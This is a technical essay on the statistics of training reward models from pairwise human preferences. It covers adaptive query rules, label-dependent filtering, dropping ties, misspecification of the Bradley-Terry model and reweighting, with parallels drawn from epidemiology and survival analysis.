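Some query rules for reward models should behave better than bandits. If the features and the pool of pairs are fixed and the estimates are consistent, a D-optimal rule increasingly uses a mix of pairs that is best at the true θ. Several mixes may be equally good, but all give the same information matrix per label, because only one matrix that the pool can produce maximizes the log-determinant. We therefore have good reason to expect the information per label to settle. An entropy rule has no such target. When developers retrain the features or generate new responses after each round, the pool keeps changing with the labels, so even a D-optimal rule has no fixed mix to approach.

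### Theory for designs chosen in advance

Statisticians have made rapid progress on the Bradley-Terry model, but mostly for pairs chosen without regard to the labels. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) proves that, for a wide range of fixed designs, all the estimated reward differences can be accurate simultaneously as the number of items grows.

They treat the comparisons as an electrical network, where each item is a junction and each comparison is a wire with a resistance of one. The main term in their bound on the error for two items is proportional to the square root of the resistance between them. Ten direct comparisons give a resistance of 0.1 if there are no other routes. Indirect routes lower the resistance further, and it is higher when two items are connected only through long chains.

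This picture shows another drawback of comparing only near-equals. If 100 items are ranked by strength and each adjacent pair is compared ten times, for 990 comparisons in total, the resistance between the best and worst items is 9.9. Spreading the same 990 comparisons evenly over all possible pairs would reduce the resistance to about 0.1 and the main error term to about a tenth of its size. The bound's second term depends on how well connected the whole network is, and it is also worse for the chain of neighbours. A comparison between neighbours provides the most information about those two items, but the analyst has to add up 99 uncertain gaps to compare the best item with the worst.

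Han and colleagues also prove that the estimated difference between two given items is asymptotically normal if the design is balanced enough. Their proofs assume the labels are independent given the full list of comparisons. They extend the result to random designs, but only those that include each pair independently with some probability, before any labels are known.

Adaptive querying violates this assumption, since the choice of a later pair can reveal an earlier label. Fang and colleagues note that the standard assumption implicitly treats the choice of comparisons as independent of the strengths, which may not hold in real comparison networks, and they suggest modelling the network and the outcomes jointly. If the rule uses only logged labels, the analyst can write down the likelihood without a joint model. But the distribution of the estimate still depends on how the rule uses those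 labels to choose pairs, and theorems about fixed designs don't cover that dependence.

### Intervals that allow for adaptive choice

One fix is to reweight the estimating equation, which sets the total score to zero. A score increment still has mean zero after it is multiplied by a weight chosen before the label arrives, so the analyst can use weights that make the variance predictable.

Suppose the rule picks pair q with probability πₜ(q) in round t, and let π*(q) be a reference probability that never changes. The weight is

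√(π*(q) / πₜ(q)).

The variance of the weighted increment contains the square of this weight, and averaging over the rule's choices multiplies it by πₜ(q). The changing probability cancels, so each round adds the same expected information as a draw from the reference distribution. If the rule picks one of two pairs with probability 0.9 and the reference probability is 0.5 for each, the weights are √(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.75 for the likely pair and √(0.5/0.1) ≈ 2.24 for the unlikely one. The square root distinguishes this method from inverse probability weighting, which can change what the fit estimates.

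The method requires known selection probabilities, and every pair in the reference distribution must have a nonzero probability. This excludes a rule that always takes the top-rated pairs. If some probabilities are very small, a few labels with very large weights could dominate the total.

Zhang and colleagues instead rely on adaptive experiments often being run in batches. The selection probabilities are fixed before each batch begins, so the ordinary theory applies within a batch, conditional on the earlier ones. They compute a least-squares estimate for each batch and then combine the estimates. They prove that the result is asymptotically normal even without a unique best arm, and it also tolerates changes in the baseline outcome between batches. The approach would be difficult to transfer to a large reward model because each batch needs enough data for its own estimate, and 125 labels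 can't determine 4,096 weights.

Confidence sequences avoid the normal approximation. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each label, and the probability that they all contain the true value is at least 95%. The experimenter can therefore look at the interval after every label and stop at any time, for any reason based on the data so far.

One construction uses the fact that the query rule drops out of the likelihood. Before each label arrives, the analyst uses the earlier data to forecast the probability of each possible answer. After the label arrives, the analyst divides the forecast probability of the observed answer by its Bradley-Terry probability under a candidate θ, and multiplies these ratios together over all labels. If the candidate is the true θ, the expected value of the next ratio is

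Σ P_θ(y) × forecast(y) / P_θ(y) = Σ forecast(y) = 1,

where the sums cover the two possible answers. The running product is therefore a martingale that starts at 1 and is never negative. By a result known as Ville's inequality, such a product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The confidence set after each label consists of all the candidates whose product is below 20.

The calculation holds for whichever pair the rule picked, so this coverage is exact for any query rule that uses only past data. The information doesn't need to stabilize or even grow. If the rule collects little information in some direction, the set stays wide in that direction. Such a guarantee could replace the fixed-design interval that Zhao and Jun quote for their querying method.

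A confidence sequence gives wider intervals than the usual method. After 100 labels on one pair, with 50 wins for each response, the usual 95% interval for the win probability is 0.40 to 0.60, while a confidence sequence whose forecasts start from a uniform prior gives 0.34 to 0.66. The extra width grows with the number of unknown weights, because the forecasts require estimating all of them, and for the last layer of a large model the intervals could be too wide to use. The guarantee also requires the Bradley-Terry probability to be correct at the true θ.

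Liu and colleagues conclude in their 2026 survey that valid inference for reward models "remains largely open" when developers collect comparisons adaptively, prompts are unevenly distributed and annotators differ. Existing corrections handle adaptive choice in small, correctly specified models. A reward model trained on real preferences has all three complications at once, and its features may also change between rounds.

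## Selection that depends on the label itself

A query rule can use every earlier label and still satisfy the third premise, as long as it fixes the pair before anyone answers and the developer keeps whatever answer comes back. Several ordinary steps in collecting preferences break this condition, because they settle what goes into the data after people have answered:

- keeping a pair only if all its annotators agree
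- asking more people until they agree, and recording only the verdict
- letting annotators skip a pair after reading it
- dropping ties
- asking for the best of several responses, then choosing which loser to record next to the winner.

*Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for several kinds of media, used one harmless filter and one that depends on the labels. It first discarded 23% of samples because the criteria for judging them were too vague or too specific. This stage was separate from the comparison of outputs, so it did not depend on which output anyone preferred. At the comparison stage, it discarded another 15% because the annotators reached no consensus, which removed evidence that two outputs are about equally good. To correct for this, an analyst would need the number of annotators per sample and the exact rule for consensus, as well as the percentage discarded.

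### The probability of recording a pair

A filter that uses the label adds the probability of keeping the pair, given its label, to each round's likelihood, which already has factors for the pair and the label. Averaged over the possible labels, this probability depends on θ, and the labels that are kept no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model.

To see what they follow instead, suppose a person picks response i from some set with conditional-logit probability, and the data then show a set S that contains i. Write π(S|i) for the probability of recording S if i wins. By Bayes' rule, the probability that i is the winner, given the recorded set, is

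P(i preferred | S) = exp(rᵢ) π(S|i) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ) π(S|j),

where the sum covers the members of S. For a pair, this means

log-odds of response 1 = r₁ − r₂ + log[π(S|1) / π(S|2)].

If the rule chooses the pair before the label exists, π(S|1) and π(S|2) are equal and the last term is zero. Otherwise, an ordinary fit counts that term as part of the reward difference.

McFadden derived this correction in 1978 for studies of where people choose to live. A city has too many dwellings to list, so the analyst records the chosen one and a few others. *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives* (Dekker and Bansal, 2021) reviews the derivation and McFadden's two conditions. "Positive conditioning" requires π(S|j) to be above zero for every member j of S, meaning that S could still have been drawn if j had been the winner. Estimates are then consistent if the analyst adds log π(S|j) to each option's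 score. "Uniform conditioning" requires π(S|j) to be the same for every member, so the added terms cancel and the ordinary likelihood is enough.

Epidemiologists use the same formula for nested case-control studies, in which researchers measure exposure only for the people who fall ill and a few controls from each risk set. *Efficiency of the maximum partial likelihood estimator for nested case control sampling* (Goldstein and Zhang, 2009) gives the example of a Swedish study of leukaemia and electromagnetic fields, with 250 patients and two controls for each. The sampled risk set always includes the patient, so it depends on the outcome the analyst wants to explain.

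Cox's partial likelihood extends to selection that depends on the label, provided that the analyst knows the selection probabilities and uses them. *Methods for the Analysis of Sampled Cohort Data* (Borgan, Goldstein and Langholz, 1995) requires the sampling to follow a "predictable sampling probability law". The sampled set may depend on who has the event, but the probabilities π(S|i) for everyone who might have it must depend only on what happened before the event. The partial likelihood then takes the form above, and Goldstein's slides *Sampling Case-Control Studies Over Time* show that its score is again a martingale with mean zero at the true parameters.

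A further assumption is that selecting someone as a control does not change that person's later risk. *Cohort Sampling Schemes for the Mantel-Haenszel Estimator* (Goldstein and Langholz, 2006) calls this independent sampling. For reward models, the equivalent is that showing a response in one pair doesn't change how people judge it in the next.

### Requiring annotators to agree

Suppose response 1 wins with probability p, two people label the pair independently, and the developer keeps it only if they agree. The share of kept pairs in which response 1 wins is

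p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

For p = 0.70, the share is 0.49/0.58 = 0.845. If the first person prefers response 1, the pair is kept with probability p, and if they prefer response 2, it is kept with probability 1 − p. The extra term in the log-odds formula is therefore log[p/(1 − p)]. This equals the reward difference, so the filter doubles that difference. With three annotators, the filter triples it, and the share rises to 0.927.

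If every pair has the same number of annotators, this stretches the reward scale but does not change the ranking. If the number varies, the ranking can change too. For example, a difference of 0.6 checked by three people looks like 1.8, while a difference of 0.8 checked by two looks like 1.6. With shared features, the fit gives too much weight to whatever is common in the heavily checked pairs.

An analyst who knows the rule can fit σ(2(r₁ − r₂)) to pairs with two annotators. This differs from McFadden's usual correction because Dekker and Bansal assume that the selection probabilities do not depend on the parameters, and here they do. The fit also recovers only part of the information the filter discarded. At p = 0.70, two labels provide 0.42 units of information about the reward difference, but the surviving pairs provide only 0.30 units per pair collected. Keeping the split pairs and entering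 one label in each direction is simpler.

Relabelling can produce the same bias without discarding any pairs. If the developer throws away each split vote and asks two new people until both agree, response 1 again has a share of 0.845. Asking a third person to break a tie produces less bias, with a share of 0.784 and a log-odds of 1.29 instead of 0.85. Neither procedure distorts the likelihood if the log contains every individual vote, because the decision to ask again then depends only on recorded labels. The final verdict may be the right label if the developer wants to predict a panel's decision rather than one person's preference.

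Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe one pair of summaries that split 22 people evenly and another on which the vote was unanimous. They ask which kind of comparison is more effective for training a reward model. Using a consensus filter assumes that the unanimous kind is, because the filter deletes the first pair. But an even split among 22 people is good evidence that the two rewards are close.

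Keeping all the votes may not be enough in practice. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar reward differences for pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they largely agreed, even when the training data included each annotator's label separately. Filtering therefore can't be the only reason reward models predict overly large reward differences on contested pairs. Restoring the discarded labels corrects the likelihood but doesn't guarantee that a large network learns to recognise disagreement.

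### Filters that favour one kind of response

Suppose a developer worries that annotators are careless when they prefer the shorter response, and drops half of those pairs at random. The filter keeps every win for the longer response but only half the wins for the shorter one, which adds log 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds of the longer response. If the two are equally good, the longer one wins two thirds of the remaining comparisons. More data will not remove this bias, because the score at equal rewards has a mean of 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 per label toward the longer response.

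The same loss of labels can be harmless if it is unrelated to the responses. Suppose a software fault loses half the wins for whichever response is on the left of the screen, and the software assigns sides at random. Each response is on the left half of the time, so a win for either survives with probability 3/4. These equal probabilities cancel if the analyst ignores the sides.

Skipping biases the recorded preferences when people who prefer one response skip more often than people who prefer the other. Some people skip a pair because both responses are long or the topic is unfamiliar. These skips cause no bias if they are equally likely whichever response a person prefers. But suppose people are evenly divided between a flattering answer and a blunt one, and 40% of those who prefer the blunt answer skip the pair rather than admit it. The blunt answer's share of recorded wins then falls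 from 50% to 0.6/1.6 = 37.5%, which lowers its log-odds by 0.51.

Developers rarely control or know these probabilities, but they can bound the resulting error if they log skips. If 20% of annotators skip a pair and the rest divide evenly, the true share who prefer response 1 must be between 40% and 60%, depending on what the people who skipped would have answered. The log-odds are then between −0.41 and 0.41. Developers can't calculate these bounds from a log that contains only completed labels.

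### Building a pair after the choice

Suppose a person picks the best of four responses, but the developer needs pairs. The developer can record the winner with one of the three losers, drawn at random. Any pair {i, j} then has a 1/3 probability of being recorded, whether i or j wins. These equal probabilities cancel, so if the four-way choice follows a conditional logit, the recorded label follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

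This is a nested case-control study with one control. *Relational event models with global covariates* (2024) uses the same design to study who interacts with whom over time. It compares each interaction with one randomly sampled pair that could have interacted at that moment but didn't. Sampling controls reduces precision. According to Goldstein's slides, a design with m − 1 random controls per case has efficiency (m − 1)/m relative to the full cohort when the covariates have no effect. That is 1/2 for one control and 3/4 for three, so a pair keeps two thirds of the information in a choice among four equally good responses.

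Now suppose the developer wants clearer contrasts, so they pair the winner with the loser that the current reward model scores lowest. The model scores A highest, then B, C and D.

| Winner | Recorded pair | Could the other response have won and produced the same pair? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A and D | No, because a win for D produces C and D |
| B | B and D | No, for the same reason |
| C | C and D | Yes |
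| D | C and D | Yes |

Under this rule, the pair {A, D} is selected only if A won, so the pair alone reveals the label. This violates positive conditioning, since π({A, D} | D) = 0, and the correct factor for the label is 1 whatever the rewards are. An ordinary fit still counts the label as a win for A over D. Even if people have no preference among the four responses, the data will show A and B beating D in every recorded comparison. The fit will then push the estimated advantage of A and B over D towards infinity, which wrongly reinforces the current model's ranking.

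The rule violates the premise because it uses the winner to complete the pair, even though the scores come from past labels and a person chose the winner. The simplest remedy is to keep all four responses in the denominator, which requires no extra labeling because the person has already compared them. Recording the winner against each of the three losers also leaves the score function with mean zero, but the usual standard errors are wrong, as with pairs taken from a ranking.

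Less extreme rules leave every label uncertain, so the correction works. Suppose that three of the four responses are long and one is short, and the developer always pairs the winner with a response of the other length. If a long response wins, it is paired with the short one with probability 1. If the short one wins, it is paired with each long response with probability 1/3. This raises a long response's log-odds of winning a recorded comparison by log 3, so if all four responses are equally good, it wins 75% of its recorded comparisons. The analyst has to add log 3 to the long response's score when fitting, or the fitted rewards will include this effect of the pairing rule.

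Epidemiologists deliberately use this design, which they call counter-matching. McFadden's 1978 examples include the same scheme for dwellings, which samples the chosen dwelling and one random dwelling from each other group. In epidemiology, researchers start with an easily obtained indication of exposure for everyone, such as a job title, and choose controls whose indication differs from the patient's. This avoids pairs in which both people have the same exposure, which carry no information. In an example from Goldstein's slides, the indication correctly identifies 95% of exposed and 90% of unexposed people. One counter-matched control per case then has an efficiency of 86%, compared with 50% for one random control. Selection that depends on the outcome can therefore reduce the number of labels needed, as long as the developer designs it and records the selection probabilities.

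Developers may also want to pair the winner with a strong loser, since comparing near-equals provides more information. Transport researchers do something similar when they oversample destinations that travellers were likely to choose. Dekker and Bansal note that researchers typically take those likelihoods from previous studies to avoid endogeneity. Suppose the current model gives responses A, B, C and D weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the developer draws the loser with probability proportional to its weight. If A wins, the developer draws B with probability 2/4. If B wins, the developer draws A with probability 4/6. The correction for A in this pair is log(0.5/0.667) = −0.29. The weights may come from earlier labels, as long as they are fixed before the person chooses.

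### Dropping ties

Some annotation tools let people say that two responses are equally good. The Bradley-Terry model does not allow ties, so a developer may drop these pairs. Whether dropping them distorts the rewards depends on how ties arise, and two old models make different assumptions about this. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies both models to a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

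Davidson's 1970 model follows Luce's axiom, so the odds of response 1 winning rather than response 2 stay at exp(r₁ − r₂) when a tie is also possible. The probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Dropping the ties doesn't change the odds between the wins, so the remaining labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, gives each response a handicap instead. With g = r₁ − r₂ and a threshold α,

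P(response 1 wins) = σ(g − α) and P(response 2 wins) = σ(−g − α),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. One can picture a person who feels a noisy difference between the responses and declares a winner only if it exceeds α. Removing the ties removes the comparisons with small perceived differences, and the stronger response wins a larger share of the rest.

The table uses a true reward difference of 1. The threshold is log 2, and Davidson's model has the same overall rate of ties.

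| | Davidson | Rao-Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 wins | 0.535 | 0.576 |
| Tie | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Response 2 wins | 0.197 | 0.155 |
| Estimated difference if the developer drops ties | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Estimated difference if each tie counts as half a win for each side | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Under Rao and Kupper's model, dropping ties also stretches reward differences unevenly. With this threshold, it multiplies very small differences by 4/3 but never adds more than 0.69 to large ones. Counting each tie as half a win for each response shrinks the difference under both models. Fang and colleagues place both models in a general family in which the outcome depends only on the difference in rewards, so reward modelling itself gives no reason to prefer either one.

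Data that include the ties can help a developer choose between the models in the table. At a reward difference of 3, the Davidson model predicts ties in 15% of comparisons and the Rao-Kupper model in 7%. The developer can fit both models, compare them, and then use the ties as evidence about the rewards. Without the ties, an analyst can't tell whether dropping them was harmless. The same uncertainty arises when annotators skip pairs they find too close to call.

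### What the logit form adds

With selection based on past labels, the logistic form had no advantage over the probit. It does have one when selection depends on the label. If the filter keeps a win for response 1 with probability k₁ and a win for response 2 with probability k₂, the log-odds among the kept labels are

r₁ − r₂ + log(k₁/k₂).

Statisticians call a known term like this an offset. The filter shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the rewards are. In a probit model, the shift depends on the rewards. Dropping half of the wins for response 2 has the same effect as adding 0.43 to the reward difference if the true difference is 0, 0.36 if it is 1, and 0.27 if it is 2. If the filter is known, an analyst can still write down the correct likelihood for the probit model, but not by adding a constant to the reward difference.

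Medical researchers have relied on this property for decades in case-control studies. They recruit people who have a disease and a comparison group who do not, so the sick are far more common in the study than in the population. Keeping every sick person and 1% of the healthy ones adds log 100, or 4.6, to the log-odds of disease for everyone. This changes only the model's constant term, so the coefficients of the risk factors stay the same. *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* (Prentice and Pyke, 1979) showed that fitting an ordinary logistic regression to these data, as if the researchers had followed a random group of people forward in time, gives the right odds ratios and large-sample variances.

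Their derivation treats the risk factors of the sick and of the healthy as random draws from two distributions. Arratia, Goldstein and Langholz (2005), in *Local central limit theorems, the high-order correlations of rejective sampling*, object that this may not hold. In one study they discuss, of 623 heart attack patients in Washington State, users of calcium channel blockers had a 60% higher risk than users of two other kinds of blood-pressure drug. If doctors' prescribing had changed during the study, each group would no longer have had a single distribution of drugs, but the comparison could still be sound. Arratia and colleagues therefore take the drugs as given and treat only the disease and the sampling as random. Their approach suits active querying better, because the mix of pairs changes from round to round. But it assumes independent outcomes, so it doesn't by itself provide intervals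 for adaptive rules.

This bias is more serious in a reward model than in a disease model. Epidemiologists can often ignore a shift in the constant term, because they mainly want to compare risks. A reward model normally has no constant term, since swapping the two responses must turn p into 1 − p, so the shift goes into whatever feature distinguishes the favoured responses. After the length filter, a fit with a feature for "is the longer response" adds 0.69 to that feature's weight and leaves the other weights correct. Without such a feature, the shift spreads over anything correlated with length, such as detail or politeness. Training a language model on either reward will push it towards longer responses.

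If the developer knows that the filter kept half of the wins for shorter responses, they can fit σ(r_long − r_short + log 2) and then leave out the log 2 when using the rewards. If they don't know what fraction it kept, the length feature keeps the filter from biasing the other weights, but it can't separate people's preference for length from the filter's effect. A random sample of unfiltered labels would separate the two.

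An offset can't replace information that the filter has removed. Suppose the filter keeps only 1% of the wins for shorter responses. If the two responses are equally good, the longer one wins 99% of the recorded comparisons, and each recorded label provides about 0.01 units of information instead of 0.25. Cain and Breslow (1988) describe a related loss in studies that measure some variables only on random samples of the sick and the healthy. Analysing those samples alone gives unbiased estimates of exposure effects, but it may be highly inefficient, partly because it ignores what the researchers already know about everyone else. A developer who keeps the labels the filter would discard can avoid both losses.

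Suppose a developer cleans the data at the end of a project by removing all of an annotator's labels because the later ones disagreed with other people's. Whether an early label stays then depends on answers that came after it, so the selection is not predictable. Case-cohort studies have a similar problem. Researchers measure a random subgroup at the start and add everyone who later falls ill, and many analyses also count those people in earlier risk sets. Nan and Wellner (2012), in *A general semiparametric Z-estimation approach for case-cohort studies*, point out that the martingale argument lacks justification for such analyses, and derive the large-sample results by a method that doesn't need predictability. Their results cover independent and identically distributed patients, so a developer who both chose pairs adaptively and cleaned the labels afterwards could not apply them directly.

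## When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the chosen pairs change the answer

Most of the guarantees so far assume that some set of true rewards gives the correct probability for every label. Under that assumption, an adaptive rule can bias the estimate in small samples, but the estimate still approaches the true θ if the rule keeps exploring. If no reward function matches the true probabilities, the model is misspecified, and the fit approaches a compromise between pairs that contradict one another. The mix of labelled pairs determines that compromise.

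### The closest Bradley-Terry model

For a pair q, let p be the true probability that people prefer response 1, and let s = σ(g) be the fitted probability, where g is the fitted reward gap. The expected log-loss on this pair is the entropy of the label plus

KL(p, s) = p log(p/s) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − s)).

This second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the fitted probability is right and positive otherwise. The entropy doesn't depend on the fitted rewards, so fitting can reduce only the divergence. With many labels, maximum likelihood therefore minimises

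Σ w(q) KL(p_q, s_q),

where w(q) is the share of labels on pair q. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this for comparisons drawn independently from a fixed distribution. If some reward function makes every divergence zero, it minimises the sum whatever the weights are. Otherwise the weights help to define the estimand, which is the quantity that the estimate approaches as data grow.

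Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with log-odds of 1, or a probability of 0.731. No rewards can reproduce this, because reward gaps of 1 between A and B and between B and C add up to a gap of 2 between A and C.

If a developer labels only the adjacent pairs, A–B and B–C, the fitted A–C gap is 2. If the developer labels only A–C, the gap is 1, and the labels say nothing about B. With equal numbers of labels on all three pairs, both adjacent gaps have the same value g, and the average score is zero when

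σ(g) + σ(2g) = 2 × 0.731.

The solution is g = 0.68, so the A–C gap is 1.37. This fit is slightly off for every pair, with probabilities of 0.66 for the adjacent pairs and 0.80 for A–C. Its total divergence over the three pairs is 0.033. The fit with an A–C gap of 2 matches two pairs exactly, but its divergence on the third is 0.083.

Different query rules lead to different compromises. Suppose each rule starts with enough random labels to put the three responses in the right order. The fitted A–C gap is then the sum of the other two, so it is always the largest. After this start, the entropy rule never labels A–C again, the largest-gap rule labels only A–C, and past-aware D-optimality converges to a mix with about a fifth of the labels on A–C.

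| Query rule | Long-run share of labels on A–C | Fitted A–C gap | Fitted probability that A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0% | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| Past-aware D-optimality | 20% | 1.54 | 0.82 |
| Random pairs | 33% | 1.37 | 0.80 |
| Largest gap | 100% | 1.00 | 0.73 |

More labels make each of these estimates more precise, but do not bring them closer together.

At the fit for random pairs, a label on A–B adds 0.066 on average to the score for A's reward, and a label on A–C subtracts the same amount. These contributions cancel only if the rule picks both pairs equally often. No θ gives the score a mean of zero for every pair the rule might choose, so the martingale argument fails.

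The query probabilities still drop out of the likelihood, but this only determines which function to maximise. Farquhar and colleagues note that David MacKay recognised the bias from selective sampling in 1992 but dismissed it, citing the likelihood principle. They reply that the principle is controversial and that this use of it assumes a well-specified model.

Pukdee and colleagues checked their result in a simulation with 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry probabilities so that no rewards could match them, while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the rewards, measured against that closest model, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 0.10 to 0.07. With the unaltered probabilities, this prediction error fell from 0.07 to 0.03.

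### Cox's estimate has the same weakness

Cox's model is misspecified if the hazard ratio changes over time. Suppose a drug halves the death rate in the first year and has no effect in the second. The treatment and control groups each have 1,000 patients, and about 10 control patients die each year. With so few deaths, the groups stay almost equal in size, so Cox's estimate of the hazard ratio is close to the ratio of recorded deaths.

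A trial that follows everyone for two years records 15 deaths on the drug and 20 without it, a ratio of 0.75. A trial that stops after one year records 5 and 10, a ratio of 0.50. If half of each group leaves at random after the first year, the numbers are 10 and 15, and the ratio is 0.67. The censoring is independent in all three trials, so it would not bias the estimate if the hazard ratio were constant. But here the hazard ratio changes after the first year, so the estimate depends on how many second-year deaths the trial records, which the censoring determines.

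In 1986, Struthers and Kalbfleisch showed that the partial-likelihood estimate from an incorrect model approaches a value defined only implicitly by an equation. Rufibach (2017) explains in *Treatment Effect Quantification for Time-to-event Endpoints* that this value depends on the censoring distribution, which depends on how quickly a trial recruits patients and how long it runs. Rufibach quotes Boyd and colleagues' complaint that these patterns "bear no relevance to the scientific objectives of a clinical trial". Gorfine and Nevo (2026), in *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, describe the limit as a weighted average of the changing log hazard ratio, with weights that depend on who remains at risk. Estimates from two trials can therefore approach different values even if the drug's effect at each moment and the control group's hazard are identical.

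Partial likelihood therefore does not prevent this problem, because its score has mean zero only if the model's relative hazards are correct. Censoring determines which times contribute to Cox's estimate, just as a query rule determines which pairs contribute to the estimated rewards.

Rufibach points out one exception, which is that the usual test of whether a drug has any effect remains valid, because the two hazards are equal, and therefore proportional, if the drug has no effect. Similarly, if people were indifferent between all responses, equal rewards would fit every pair, and the choice of pairs could not change the estimand.

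Trial statisticians have two remedies. Gorfine and Nevo suggest fixing a common follow-up period and allowing no other censoring. Rufibach describes a method from Xu and O'Quigley (2000) that instead changes the estimator to approximate an average effect over all event times, including those that censoring would hide. In the trial that loses half its patients, counting each second-year death twice restores the ratio of 0.75. Reward model developers can likewise sample pairs from the distribution they care about or reweight the labels they have.

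### Where human preferences depart from the model

Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to another. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for noise, but differences between annotators can make it wrong. Suppose half the annotators have reward gaps of 3 between A and B and between B and C, and the other half have no preference. The model is exactly right for each half, but the log-odds for the whole population are 0.98 for the adjacent pairs and 1.09 for A–C, very close to the values in the three-response example.

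A similar effect occurs in survival analysis, where patients differ in their underlying risk (frailty) and in how they respond to treatment. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* shows that these differences can make the observed hazard ratio change over time even if the causal hazard ratio is constant. A developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to could avoid the problem in a reward model by fitting separate rewards for each group.

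Annotators whose individual preferences are consistent can also form a cycle as a group. If a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Labeling the three pairs equally often gives all three responses the same fitted reward. Labeling only A–B and B–C gives a fitted probability of 0.80 that A beats C, when the true probability is 0.33.

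In this example the largest-gap rule has no fixed estimand, so repetitions would disagree even with unlimited labels. After a random start, the three fitted rewards are almost equal, and chance determines which gap is largest. The rule eventually labels only one pair, which is equally likely to be any of the three. If it settles on A–B, A ends up on top, C in the middle and B at the bottom. A finishes above C in two thirds of repetitions, although two thirds of people prefer C to A.

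People may also judge hard pairs by different standards. Suppose two responses differ only in length. On everyday prompts, the longer one wins half the time. On technical prompts, where annotators can't easily check the content, it wins 73% of the time. If 10% of prompts are technical, the longer response wins 52% of comparisons overall, which is a log-odds of 0.09. Suppose a rule then sends 90% of its queries to technical prompts because the reward model is least certain there. The longer response now wins 71% of the labelled comparisons, a log-odds of 0.89. A reward model with a single weight for length will apply this strong preference to everyday prompts too. A separate weight for technical prompts would fix the error, but the developer has to know to add it.

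If annotators' standards drift, the timing of queries matters in the same way. Suppose annotators favour longer responses at first but stop after new instructions. The fitted weight for length then depends on how many pairs that differ in length the rule selected before the change. Adaptive rules tend to select different kinds of pairs early and late, so a change in standards can look like a difference between pairs.

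The way developers create pairs can also cause misspecification. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry model fits if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently from two distributions. The reward is then the logarithm of the response's probability under the preferred distribution divided by its probability under the rejected one. A response that is three times as common among preferred responses as among rejected ones gets a reward of log 3, or about 1.10. Developers break this independence when they make the preferred response by editing the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues treat that as a warning sign, but it doesn't prove misspecification because preferences can follow the model without this independence.

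### Networks that learn their own features

A large network can learn that length matters only for technical prompts, so it removes some of the misspecification of a simple linear model. But if it gives each response a single number, its A–C gap is still the sum of its A–B and B–C gaps. The three-response example therefore applies to scalar reward models of any size.

The chosen pairs also affect which features a network learns, whereas a linear model with fixed features learns only the weights on them. If the data contain few pairs in which one program works and the other doesn't, the network may never learn features that distinguish working code from broken code. Refitting only the last layer can't fix this, because it leaves the features unchanged.

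The effect on later queries depends on the rule. If a working program and a broken one have almost the same features, the feature difference d is close to zero. D-optimality rates the pair low because its formula implies that the label would provide little information. The entropy rule rates it high because the fitted probability is close to 0.5. D-optimality can therefore leave the model poor at telling such programs apart, a failure the entropy rule would tend to correct.

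Pukdee and colleagues measure a related problem that they call low connectivity. It occurs when two reward functions that the network could represent make almost the same predictions on the labelled pairs but different ones on the responses of interest. The labels then do little to distinguish the two functions, so the training procedure largely determines the result.

### Weighting labels towards a declared target

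Instead of leaving the compromise to the query rule, an analyst can choose it. This requires a target distribution π*(q), which gives the probability of each pair in the population of interest. The rule must also pick pairs at random with known probabilities πₜ(q). The analyst then multiplies the loss for each label by

π*(q) / πₜ(q).

This is inverse probability weighting. Averaged over the pairs that the rule might pick and the answers people might give, the weighted score is

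Σ πₜ(q) × [π*(q)/πₜ(q)] × (p_q − s_q) d_q = Σ π*(q)(p_q − s_q) d_q.

The selection rule's probabilities cancel, so the average weighted score is the same whatever happened earlier. This average is zero at the θ closest to the truth under the target distribution, so the sum of the weighted scores is a martingale at that θ even though the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. The square-root weights that stabilise the variance under a correct model do not have this property, because the square root of πₜ(q) remains in the average.

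In the three-response example, suppose the rule picks each adjacent pair with probability 0.45 and A–C with probability 0.10. The unweighted A–C gap approaches 1.74. If the target gives each pair a probability of one third, the weights are 0.74 for the adjacent pairs and 3.33 for A–C, and the weighted gap approaches 1.37.

Weighting the labels usually increases the variance. A common approximation for the effective number of labels is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this measure, 1,000 labels in the example count as about 620 equally weighted ones. If the rule picked A–C with probability 0.01, that pair's weight would be 33, and 1,000 labels would count as only about 90. Analysts can cap the largest weights, but this brings back some of the bias.

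If a deterministic rule never selects A–C, there is no A–C label whose weight the analyst could increase. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making such a rule random, either by turning the ratings into probabilities with a softmax or by picking a pair uniformly at random some fixed fraction of the time. If 10% of queries are chosen uniformly at random, each of the three pairs has a probability of at least 0.033. The developer has to log the probabilities when the rule makes each choice, because later versions of the reward model would give different ones.

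Choosing the target is harder than computing the weights. Developers will use the rewards on typical prompts with responses from the language model they are training, so pairs of those responses are a natural target. But training changes the responses, so weights computed at the start may be unsuitable by the end.

If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the weighted and unweighted fits approach the same rewards, and weighting usually just makes the estimates less precise. The developer can therefore compare the two fits, and a difference too large to be sampling error suggests the model is wrong.

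### From chatbot rankings to wine sales

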